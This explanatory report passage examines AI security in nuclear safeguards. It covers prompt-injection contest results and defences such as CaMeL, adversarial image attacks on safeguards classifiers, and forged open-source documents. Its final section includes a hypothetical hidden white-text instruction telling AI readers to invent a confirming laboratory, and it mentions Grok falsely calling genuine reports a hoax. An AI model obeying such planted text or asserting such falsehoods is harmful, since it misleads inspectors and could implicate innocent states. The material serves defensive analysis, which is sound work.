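Willison's test applies to data theft. Sabotage through bad advice requires less, because the attacker only needs the assistant to read untrusted text and an employee to act on its answer.

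### How often attacks succeed

In March and April 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. The agents had simulated tools and explicit rules, such as never showing one patient another's medical records. Participants could argue with the agents directly or plant text in material the agents would read. An automated judge scored the results, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

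About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 rule violations, or roughly 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly. Measured per user session rather than per attempt, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The higher rate for indirect injections is a concern for assistants whose purpose is to read other people's documents. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. One attack per job broke the rules in 20% to 60% of jobs, and ten attacks per job brought most models close to 100%. Because these attacks had all succeeded before, the figures show what an attacker with many proven attacks can do and would overstate a beginner's chances.

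A follow-up contest concentrated on indirect injection and required the agent's final answer to hide the attack, which brings it closer to EchoLeak. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 was compromised at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. One template, which described the model as being inside a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange.

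Machines may exceed the upper bound for human contestants, however. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, solely to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's arena, where human attackers managed 13%. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but other well-funded organisations could presumably train something similar.

Models have become much more resistant in 2026. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.79% for its successor, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude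 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Progress has not been steady, though. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Norwegian researchers point out that the earlier Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

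An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Astra's average rate of 0.21%, the chance is 19% after 100 attempts and passes 50% at about 330, which is as many outside emails as a large office receives in a morning.

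Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and near certainty after 200, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost every attack, so repeating an unsuitable attack adds little. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

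But attackers learn, and they can practise where the target can't see them. GPT-Red practised against a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, and the attack it then used on the real machine changed prices and cancelled another customer's order. Attacks also carry over between models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' contest worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The first hostile document a plant receives may therefore be the thousandth version its author has tried, and the plant's own logs would not show the earlier versions.

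### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Input filters like the one Aim evaded are the easiest defence to add because they don't require changes to the assistant. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Few attacks in a fixed set worked without the filter, and none worked with it. But the filter also blocked so much legitimate material that the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the attacks were adapted to the defence, 8.2% succeeded, a higher rate than the fixed set had reached without any filter. Few plants would pay for an assistant that fails at nearly half its work, and a plant that loosened the filter would lose some of the protection.

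Training the model to resist attacks seems to reduce its usefulness less. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, against defender models, rewarding GPT-Red for each successful attack and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their task. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The success rate of one type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 and fell below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals. A plant that buys a model trained this way gets the protection without doing anything, but can't inspect or improve it.

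The principle of least privilege is to give each user or program only the access its task requires. Applied to EchoLeak, it would mean never putting text from an outside email in the model's input alongside confidential files. This would make the assistant less useful, since people often want an answer that combines a customer's message with internal records. Narrower tasks also help. In *AutoDojo*'s simulated banking tasks, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the agent to decide what to do, and 13.9% when the request fully specified the task.

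CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed to restore the separation that databases have. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

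Suppose an engineer asks such an assistant to find this week's emails about a pump and send a summary to the shift manager. The first model writes the plan before any email is opened, so no email can add a step to it. The second model may read a planted request to send files elsewhere, but it can only return text, which the software stores as untrusted. If that text changed the recipient's address, the rules should block the message because the address came from an outside source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections on AgentDojo, a common test with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, while completing about as many tasks as an undefended assistant.

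CaMeL controls what the assistant does more reliably than what it reports. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it against a subtler attack, in which planted text imitates the formatting of a record instead of giving a command, so the model mistakes the attacker's words for a trusted entry. With its rules switched off, CaMeL reduced the attack's success rate only from 49.1% to 25.0%, because the second model still extracted wrong values. The test also exposed a fault in the published software that could let data lose its "untrusted" label when the second model extracted it, and then pass the rules unchallenged.

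Someone also has to write the rules. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful attacks on a related design that limits an agent to permitted workflows, but the test assumed ideal rules for each task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists CaMeL's ability to work without retraining the model as an advantage for businesses, but warns that plans written in Python are hard to check in advance. A fixed plan also suits open-ended work poorly, because the next step depends on what the last document contained. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans to remain useful, but concedes that this lets untrusted data influence the plan again. Looking up a procedure needs little replanning, so CaMeL should suit document search at a plant better than fault diagnosis.

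Combining defences does slow attackers down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them beat the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. That success rate is still high if the target is valuable.

### Can training solve it?

The main argument for a solution inside the model is that failures fell eighteenfold from one model to the next, with no reported loss of ability, a better result than any filter has achieved. Developers can also keep training on new examples from attackers that improve automatically. If failures keep falling at that pace, successful injections might become rare enough to treat like any other component fault. A model that reliably recognised hostile instructions would also protect the open-ended agents that CaMeL's fixed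 plans don't suit.

Those who would contain the problem instead doubt that a low average is much guide to what a determined attacker could do. Dziemian and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions, because the same attacks worked across so many models. Gruss thinks a lasting fix requires separating instructions from data more clearly, though he accepts that future models might do this themselves. OpenAI also combines training with monitoring and other safeguards, and in December 2025 it warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

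The value of these results depends on whether training against known attackers protects against new ones. Astra's 99.79% comes from tests with GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with GPT-Red's methods. The Gray Swan figure, which is less favorable, is better evidence because the attacks came from outside, but they were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to Astra. The results support choosing a recent, well-trained model over an older one, but they do not justify giving it access that would be disastrous if an attack succeeded.

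For a nuclear plant, containment is the safer defence to rely on, though the model's own resistance to malicious instructions can make incidents rarer. The plant can check for itself that a server has no outgoing connection or that an account cannot change records, but it has to take the model's resistance largely on trust. Neither defence stops a doctored manual that gives the wrong pressure limit, because the manual contains no instruction to resist and triggers no forbidden action, so an assistant working as designed will pass the wrong limit on.

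## Image recognition in nuclear inspections, and images altered to fool it

Even without tampering with a camera, an inspected state can mislead safeguards inspectors who rely on its footage by staging what it records. Inspectors have begun to use image classifiers to sort this footage, and nobody may ever look at what a classifier discards.

### Why the footage takes so long to review

Each surveillance camera at a nuclear site runs around the clock and produces thousands of images, very few of which are relevant. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* describes the older method, in which software picks out images where something has changed within a marked area, such as the space above a fuel pond. A passing worker can trigger the software as easily as a fuel container can.

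Euratom's inspectors review the footage in a room in Luxembourg. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) describe the same work at the IAEA as slow and requiring intense focus. In *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022) report that a growing number of facilities require analysis in near real time, while the IAEA has a rising workload and a tight budget.

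### A small model for each camera

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, has built a tool called the Next Generation Model Trainer. According to the JRC's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events that inspectors must review by 98%, from 700 in six months to 11. Euratom is introducing it at nuclear installations across the EU.

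The design follows from a shortage of training data. Facilities differ too much for one model to suit them all, and *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) notes that inspectorates can't send such sensitive images to an outside company for labelling. Inspectors therefore train the models themselves. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A large vision model, already trained on other pictures, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a much smaller classifier learns from the inspector's examples which lists represent relevant images. To reduce labelling, the software selects the images that would most improve the classifier for the inspector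 to label, then copies each label to similar images.

Euratom and IAEA staff co-wrote the paper, and both inspectorates helped validate the tool. The JRC states in its announcement that the tool still spots "everything that matters", but gives neither a miss rate nor the number of relevant events behind the claim. The strength of the evidence depends on that number. If all 11 events in the JRC's example were relevant and the tool missed none, the result could not rule out a miss rate as high as 24% with 95% confidence, because a tool with that miss rate would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 11. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 relevant events without a miss. The validation campaign may well have covered far more events than the example.

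The IAEA has trained its own models to recognise casks of spent fuel moving from ponds to dry storage at CANDU plants, whose footage is particularly burdensome to review. The software flags these movements and fills in part of the inspector's report. Thomas and colleagues found it far more accurate than motion detection. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports an earlier test on 475 images, in which a model trained on about 1,900 images scored 92.9% mean average precision. This measure combines false alarms and misses across all sensitivity settings, so it does not give the share of casks an inspector would miss at the setting in use.

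### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

Any such classifier gives each event a score, and the inspectorate sets the threshold above which a person reviews the event. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. The example below uses the JRC's figures of 700 and 11 events and assumes that ten events are relevant, each review takes five minutes, and the classifier's errors are independent.

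| Setting | Events to review | Inspector's time | Miss rate | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 11 | 55 minutes | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Loose | 70 | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |

The looser setting adds 59 reviews and prevents 0.4 misses on average, or about 148 reviews (12 hours of work) for each miss prevented. The extra work is justified if preventing a miss is worth more than 12 hours to the inspectorate. A single trip to remeasure material could take longer than that, and a miss that concealed a diversion would defeat the purpose of the inspection. The looser setting would still remove 90% of the original workload.

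Some misses are also easier to notice than others. If the filter misses a transfer that the operator declared, the inspector sees a transfer in the books that isn't in the footage and looks for it. An undeclared transfer has no entry in the books, so nothing prompts a search. A miss rate measured on declared, routine transfers may also not apply to undeclared ones, because someone hiding a transfer will probably not carry it out in the usual way.

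### FatCat and searching footage with words

*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, avoids training a model for each camera. It uses multimodal foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that handle both pictures and text. Such a model can turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are directly comparable, so that the list for a photograph of a cask is close to the list for the words "fuel cask". An inspector can then type a description and get the closest images, much as RAG finds the passages closest to a question.

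The team tried its tools during a training exercise, on images made to resemble safeguards footage. The software looked for objects overnight, and the researchers presented the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search with text, which suggests that the search is convenient but does not show how many relevant images it would miss.

FatCat and the JRC's tool seem to suit different jobs. An inspector has to show the JRC's classifiers in advance what is relevant, which works for a known process at a known site. FatCat can search for something nobody has labelled, but the user still has to think of the right words, and may not think to describe an undeclared activity.

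The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, suggests exploring multimodal models to detect unexpected movements in footage. It also lists sorting written open sources as one of AI's current benefits, but concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

### Sandia's altered cylinders

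Real safeguards images are confidential, so researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on inspection technology, made a public substitute called Limbo. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, by Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, describes one million computer-generated images of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Cylinders 30 inches across hold uranium enriched up to 5%, and 48-inch ones hold natural or depleted uranium. The images also include look-alikes such as propane tanks and beer kegs, and there is a small set of real photographs for testing.

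Models trained on Limbo made odd mistakes even without an attacker. One labelled both a person and a 30-inch cylinder as 48-inch cylinders. Sandia National Laboratories also found that image backgrounds had an unexpectedly large effect and that models were learning the wrong features.

In 2023 Farley and Katinas, in *Deep Deception*, tested what a deliberate attack could do. They took a highly accurate classifier and a subset of the Limbo images and applied a method that the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published in 2017. The method looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. If *x* is the original image and δ is the list of changes to its pixels, it searches for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

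‖δ‖² + *c* · *g*(*x* + δ)

The term ‖δ‖² measures the size of the change. The function *g* is positive while the classifier gives the right label and zero once it gives a wrong one, and *c* sets the balance between keeping the change small and causing a wrong label. Without changing the classifier, a program repeatedly works out how each pixel affects the sum and adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it.

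Changes too small to see can fool a classifier because an attack can make so many of them. A Limbo image is 720 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or about 1.6 million numbers. The attack can shift a large share of them slightly, each in the direction that pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, and the effects add up.

Every attacked image fooled the classifier, and people could not see the changes. The attack also worked on images with more than one target object. In an earlier presentation, also titled *Deep Deception*, Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022) reported making a model mistake a photograph of a cooling tower for something else, and a photograph of something else for a cooling tower.

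Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a check for tampering that uses the fast Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns from broad to very fine. Tampering can leave unusual traces in these patterns even when the picture looks normal. They report in their abstract that the check can detect attacks, but they don't say there how often it does. An attacker who knows about the check would be harder to catch, because they could search for alterations that leave no such traces. In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a 2022 Sandia position paper, Wendt warned that new attacks had quickly overcome most defences. Wendt expected no single cure but thought defenders would gradually assemble a set of useful techniques, as they had against spam.

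### Attacks on newer models

Sandia attacked a classifier built for one task, but large models that combine images and text, the kind FatCat uses, are also vulnerable to altered images. *XSPA* (2026) explains that these models use one numerical representation of an image for several tasks, so a single altered image can cause errors in search, classification and captioning.

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (November 2026) is the closest to FatCat because it attacks image search. In one example, alterations prepared on one model, CLIP, also disrupted another, ALBEF. In a search of everyday photographs, the matching picture fell out of the top five results. An inspector searching for a cask might therefore never see its picture. But the attack also replaced words in the text, and an inspected state can't change the query an inspector types, so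 the example probably overstates the danger to such a tool.

Attackers can also fool a model without having a copy of it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) improves attacks on models whose internals are hidden. It cites an earlier method with a claimed success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, three models that newer models have since overtaken. None of this research tested FatCat or the JRC's tool, but it suggests that an inspectorate that builds on a publicly available vision model should assume a state can practise attacks on its own copy. Such practice would be less exact against the JRC's small classifiers, which are trained privately for each camera.

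### What an attacker would have to get past

The Carlini-Wagner attack on Limbo required detailed knowledge of the classifier and the ability to change the digital image before the classifier received it. Keeping the model secret is weak protection. According to *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), attacks often carry over between models trained for the same task, even if their designs and training data differ.

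Changing an image without being detected is much harder if the camera authenticates it. The camera can use a secret key to compute a short code, called a digital signature, from each image, and the inspectorate's software checks that the code and image still match. Changing even one pixel breaks the match, so an alteration too faint for people to see is as easy to detect as a crude one. This removes the main advantage of Sandia's attack.

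Plachinda and Reyes (2022), in *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, describe an attack in which a state intercepts data on its way from a facility to the IAEA and alters it, so that the agency's models no longer reflect what the plant is doing. They propose a test system for studying such threats. Encryption stops the interceptor from reading the data, but it does not by itself prove that the data arrived unchanged, so inspectors also need a signature to authenticate it. The signing key has to be inside the camera, in a building that the state controls, so the camera's housing must show lasting traces if anyone opens it. Sandia National Laboratories develops this kind of tamper indication, along with authentication, encryption and seals.

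Seals provide evidence that doesn't depend on image recognition, so an inspector can find a broken seal on a container even when the classifier has discarded the footage of someone opening it. The Joint Research Centre's *Advanced Safeguards Measurement, Monitoring and Modelling Laboratory* also develops systems that monitor an area with lasers. To remove material unnoticed, a state would have to defeat several of these measures at once, so an altered image alone is a poor way to hide a diversion.

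Human review would stop Sandia's attack too, as long as a person looks at the image, because the changes are invisible and the person still sees a cylinder. But in the JRC's example, the software sets aside 689 of 700 events, and inspectors concentrate on the other 11. Their "full human oversight" therefore protects well against false alarms but hardly at all against the software setting aside an event it should have flagged.

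### When the scene itself is staged

A signature proves that an image came from a particular camera and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show whether someone altered the scene to deceive. In 2018, Communications of the ACM recounts, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle that Google's image recognition system consistently classified as a rifle from different angles. Because the deception was in the object, an authenticated camera would have signed a genuine picture of it. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes camouflage designed to deceive machine vision.

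A state would find this harder than the students did. It knows where the camera is and what the camera sees, but it can't test its camouflage on the inspectorate's own classifier, and it learns which events the classifier flagged only if inspectors later ask about them. A visiting inspector might also notice strange patterns on a container. A dummy container is simpler, requires no knowledge of AI, and could fool both a classifier and a person watching the footage. Weighing the container or measuring its radiation should expose it, which is a good reason not to take fewer measurements just because reviewing footage becomes cheaper.

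The inspected state can also influence what the classifier learns. Wendt describes a poisoning experiment in which researchers put small yellow rectangles on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs, so that the model misread any stop sign with such a mark. In the JRC's system the inspectors do the labelling, so the state can't mislabel the images itself, but the examples come from the state's own buildings. If an operator made an unusual movement often enough during training and had an innocent explanation for it, inspectors might label it irrelevant and teach the classifier to ignore it.

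### When the review software is compromised

Authentication protects an image only until the software has checked its signature. An intruder who controls the review software could let every image pass the check and then drop selected events from the inspector's list. A malicious update or a tampered vision model could do the same. *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* (Smartt, Anderson and colleagues) therefore treats inspectors' equipment and software as targets in their own right. The JRC trained its models in what it calls a very secure environment, with strict limits on data. That should keep most outsiders away, but it protects less against an insider or a compromised supplier.

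Inspectors would probably not notice such an attack through ordinary use, because the missing events would leave no gap on the screen. RAND, a US research organisation, similarly says that how soon anyone detects an attack on military AI depends on luck, how often people spot-check the results, and statistical alerts.

Random spot checks work well against software that routinely hides events, but poorly against a single, carefully chosen deletion. Suppose an inspector reviews a random 10% of the 689 events that the software discarded. This takes 69 reviews, or a little under six hours at five minutes each. If the software has hidden one event, the inspector has a 10% chance of finding it. If it has hidden ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

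An inspectorate can also run a second review program on a separate computer, provided that the original footage is stored where the first program cannot alter it. An image altered to fool one modern classifier may also fool another. The old change-detection software is less accurate, but it works so differently that it would be a useful second check. It could at least show that something moved when the classifier reported nothing.

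### Checking the operator's own instruments

A state could also falsify data other than footage. Plant operators record a great deal about their own processes for safety, security and accounting. Inspectors would like to use these readings but seldom do, partly because the instruments belong to the party under inspection.

In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing in Facility Operations*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) developed a machine learning algorithm that recognises activities of interest in the combined readings from instruments at a nuclear facility. They then used machine learning to assess how hard it would be to hide those activities with false readings, assuming that inspectors had authenticated some of the instruments and the operator could falsify the rest.

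One physical event usually affects several instruments, and the approach relies on this. Moving a container of radioactive liquid, for example, might change a tank's weight, its temperature and the radiation nearby. An operator who falsifies the weight and temperature but can't tamper with an authenticated radiation monitor has to invent figures that match the monitor's readings from minute to minute. Each additional authenticated instrument makes this harder.

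Attackers can also falsify sensor readings to mislead the people who run a reactor, but in safeguards the operator may be the one falsifying them. The operator then has an advantage, because it knows the process better than the inspectors do and can rehearse with real data. Faulty sensors and unusual but legitimate work would also disrupt the normal pattern and cause false alarms. Even before anyone trusts the method to catch cheating, an inspectorate that can afford only a few authenticated instruments could use it to work out which ones would make a false record hardest to invent.

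## Language models reading open sources for the IAEA

The IAEA collects published documents about the states it inspects because they can point to work a state never declared. Anyone in the world can publish such a document, whereas the state controls what happens in front of a camera at its own plant. Machine learning already helps to sort the documents, and the agency is now looking at what language models could add.

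### How the agency evaluates a state

The IAEA combines a state's declarations, findings from IAEA inspectors and instruments, and any other information relevant to safeguards. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists this other information as scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases, social media, satellite images and information from other governments. Experts validate open-source information before the agency combines it with the rest, and a state evaluation group weighs all of it together.

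Open sources mostly help the IAEA decide where to look next. Suppose a state has declared no reprocessing, but chemists at one of its universities publish a paper on separating plutonium from spent fuel. The paper proves little, since the work may be legitimate research, but it gives the agency a reason to check trade records, buy a satellite image of the laboratory or ask the state for an explanation.

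The IAEA collects far too many open-source items for people to read. It announced in 2018 that new software had raised its collection from tens of thousands of items a year to 140 million (IAEA, 2018). Reading them all at one minute each would occupy about 1,400 people full time.

A tool called the Open-Source Information System crawls the web continuously and lets analysts review, tag and annotate what it finds. Analysts also search for scientific papers by keyword, which misses papers that use other words. To help find these, the agency built prototypes that rank new documents by predicted relevance and assign them to a stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment. Parada and colleagues add that the agency wanted to measure how similar documents are, which could reveal a new line of research in one state or shared research between two. Agency staff Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude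 (2024) write in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* that machine learning has improved the collection and review of information. Their other examples include detecting changes between satellite images and comparing particles from environmental samples with a global database.

Even an accurate filter leaves a lot to read. Suppose 10,000 of the 140 million items matter, and a filter passes all of them along with 1% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 1.4 million items, and only about one in 140 would matter. As with camera footage, a stricter filter would miss more of the items that matter.

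Language models could translate and summarise documents and extract names, places and materials from them. The IAEA lists processing information in many languages, including inside its "secure airgapped network", among its priorities for 2026. At the IAEA's 2025 workshop on AI for verification, experts called hallucination an inevitable feature of current generative AI and suggested considering smaller, more transparent models for finding and classifying text. Small classifiers also have a security benefit, because they return only a score or a label, and an instruction planted in a document has no obvious way to make them do anything else.

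### Argonne's test of finding places in text

A report that a state is building something is much more useful if the IAEA knows where to point a satellite. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, from Argonne National Laboratory, evaluates how well language models identify locations from open-source text. The researchers focused on ambiguous place names, imprecise descriptions and misinformation. They checked the models' answers against authoritative geographic data and had people review the answers.

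The report concluded that language models could speed up the work considerably, but that their output needs systematic checking before anyone relies on it. Its abstract names no models and gives no accuracy figures with or without the checks, so it supports checking but doesn't show how much it improves accuracy.

Geographic data would probably help most when a model invents a town or gives coordinates 200 kilometres from the town it names, because a comparison with an official list of places exposes the mistake. Ambiguous names are harder to resolve. If a paper mentions uranium work "near Hyderabad", a list of places can show that there is a Hyderabad in both India and Pakistan, but not which one the writer meant. A vague description, such as "in the hills south of the capital", should be recorded as an area of perhaps hundreds of square kilometres, but a model may return a single point,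 which an analyst could mistake for a known site.

Geographic data gives almost no protection against misinformation. A competent forger will choose a real town and get the coordinates right, so the false report will pass every geographic check. Passing may make the report look more credible, because the analyst sees a location marked as verified.

### False suspicion and missed signals

A false document could make the agency suspect an innocent state. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could use AI to forge satellite images that implicate another. Governments may also give the agency information directly, which has led to investigations into undeclared nuclear work. The agency checks such information, and its former director general Mohamed ElBaradei wrote that the checks could be as simple as "google searches and common sense". In March 2003, he told the UN Security Council that documents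 describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

People caught that forgery in a small set of documents. A large set is harder to check, a concern that arose in 2018 when Israel announced that its agents had taken 55,000 files and 183 CDs from Tehran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that even a little false information could set off a flurry of unnecessary snap inspections. Andreas Persbo, who ran Vertic, a London organisation that advises governments on verification, worried about false assumptions fed into analytical software: "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real" (Bloomberg, *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump*, 2018).

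A state with something to hide wants the opposite result, a missed signal. It can keep its scientists from publishing, or have them describe sensitive work in ordinary industrial terms that a relevance model scores low. It could also publish many plausible but worthless papers, which would waste analysts' time even if a careful reading exposed every one. If analysts can read the 200 highest-ranked items a day and 50 of those are decoys, they lose a quarter of their reading time, and 50 other items go unread.

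Forgeries can also lead people to dismiss genuine evidence. EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, a collection of fact-checks from European public broadcasters, describes both kinds of mistake during a war in the Middle East. Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that a Google tool identified as made with Google's AI. The chatbot Grok wrongly insisted for hours that another image was old and called media reports about it a hoax. An agency that used a general-purpose chatbot to check images could likewise dismiss a genuine picture of an undeclared building.

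Altering images to hide buildings is older than AI. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish state agency that covered a government headquarters with trees and fields in aerial photographs. The IAEA is partly protected because it buys satellite images itself, and it bought about three times as many in 2023 as in 2017. A state hiding a building this way would have to deceive several satellite companies, whereas it can post a forged picture online in minutes.

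### Confidential data and the Atomic Canyon agreement

The third harm is leakage. States give the IAEA inventories of their nuclear material and the designs of their facilities on the understanding that it will keep them confidential. A thief, saboteur or rival government could use this information. A leak would also give states a reason to tell inspectors as little as their agreements allow.

The agency keeps confidential safeguards information in what it calls an "autonomous IT environment". But evaluating a state requires comparing that information with text from the web. SGLake, a planned platform, would bring together data from many sources and support AI tools. A language model that read both the confidential files and the web documents would be exposed to an attack like EchoLeak, and the air gap would be the main barrier to a leak.

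Analysts still have to work outside the air gap, where their searches and purchases can show what interests the agency. If a model inside the secure network advised an analyst to buy an image of particular coordinates, the order would reveal the agency's interest in that place to the satellite company. A hijacked model could leak confidential details by recommending a search that contained them. The agency could reduce the risk by having one model, with no access to confidential files, read the web documents and pass only short fields, such as a place, a date and a quotation, to a second model that has access. Access controls would also have to apply to whatever the second model retrieved. The IAEA lists role-based access among the capabilities it wants help developing.

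The agency's agreement with Atomic Canyon, the company behind NIVA, concerns less sensitive material. Trey Lauderdale and Rafael Grossi signed it in Vienna during a symposium on AI and nuclear energy scheduled for 3 and 4 December (IAEA, 2025). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agreement is meant to make the agency's unclassified information, including its publications, easier to find. Atomic Canyon may use IAEA data to refine its models, and the partners intend to distribute AI tools trained on the agency's information and data sets.

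None of this gives the company a role in evaluating states or access to their confidential declarations. But "data sets" is a loose term, so a published list of what the company receives would prevent misunderstandings. Representatives of the US Departments of State and Energy attended the signing, and the magazine connects the partnership with President Trump's policy of deploying American reactors faster. Because the IAEA inspects America's rivals, it has to expect questions about this US connection, even if it shares only public documents.

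### One invented paper, from the web to an evaluation

Suppose a government wants the IAEA to suspect its neighbour, which has declared no enrichment work. It fabricates a short conference paper in which two chemists test how well a nickel alloy withstands uranium hexafluoride, at a laboratory outside a real town in the neighbouring country. It adds an instruction, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to report that a second laboratory has confirmed the result, and posts the paper on the website of a conference that never took place.

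The agency's crawler finds the paper and copies it into the library. It can save the original file, the web address and the date, but it cannot check whether the paper is true. A registration lookup might show that the conference's website is three weeks old. This would catch a hasty forger but miss one who had set up the site a year earlier.

The ranking model scores the forged paper highly because it contains the vocabulary of relevant papers, and the fuel-cycle classifier files it under enrichment. Both models are right about the subject, but they assess nothing else, so ranking does not detect the forgery and brings it to an analyst's attention sooner.

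A language model then extracts the authors, the material, the place and the main claims. The town exists, so the geographic check succeeds. If the hidden instruction also works, the model adds a second laboratory to the record. Software can catch this by converting each page to an image and running text recognition on it, since white letters on a white page disappear. The analyst could also require an exact quotation for every claim and look for it on the visible page. Either check removes the invented confirmation but leaves the rest of the forged paper intact.

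The expert who validates the paper is the person most likely to catch the forgery. A search should show that the chemists have published nothing else, that their institute doesn't list them and that nobody else attended the conference. The expert might also notice that the corrosion rates are implausible. A forgery that used the names of real chemists would go undetected for longer, perhaps until someone compared it with their other work or wrote to them. These checks take time, and a busy analyst may skip them if a fluent summary already mentions two laboratories.

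If the paper gets through, the evaluation group looks for evidence the forger could not easily supply, such as a purchased satellite image or uranium particles from the site. Finding no such evidence would weaken the suspicion but might not end it, because a well-hidden laboratory would also look like an ordinary building. The neighbour might face months of questions about something it never did.

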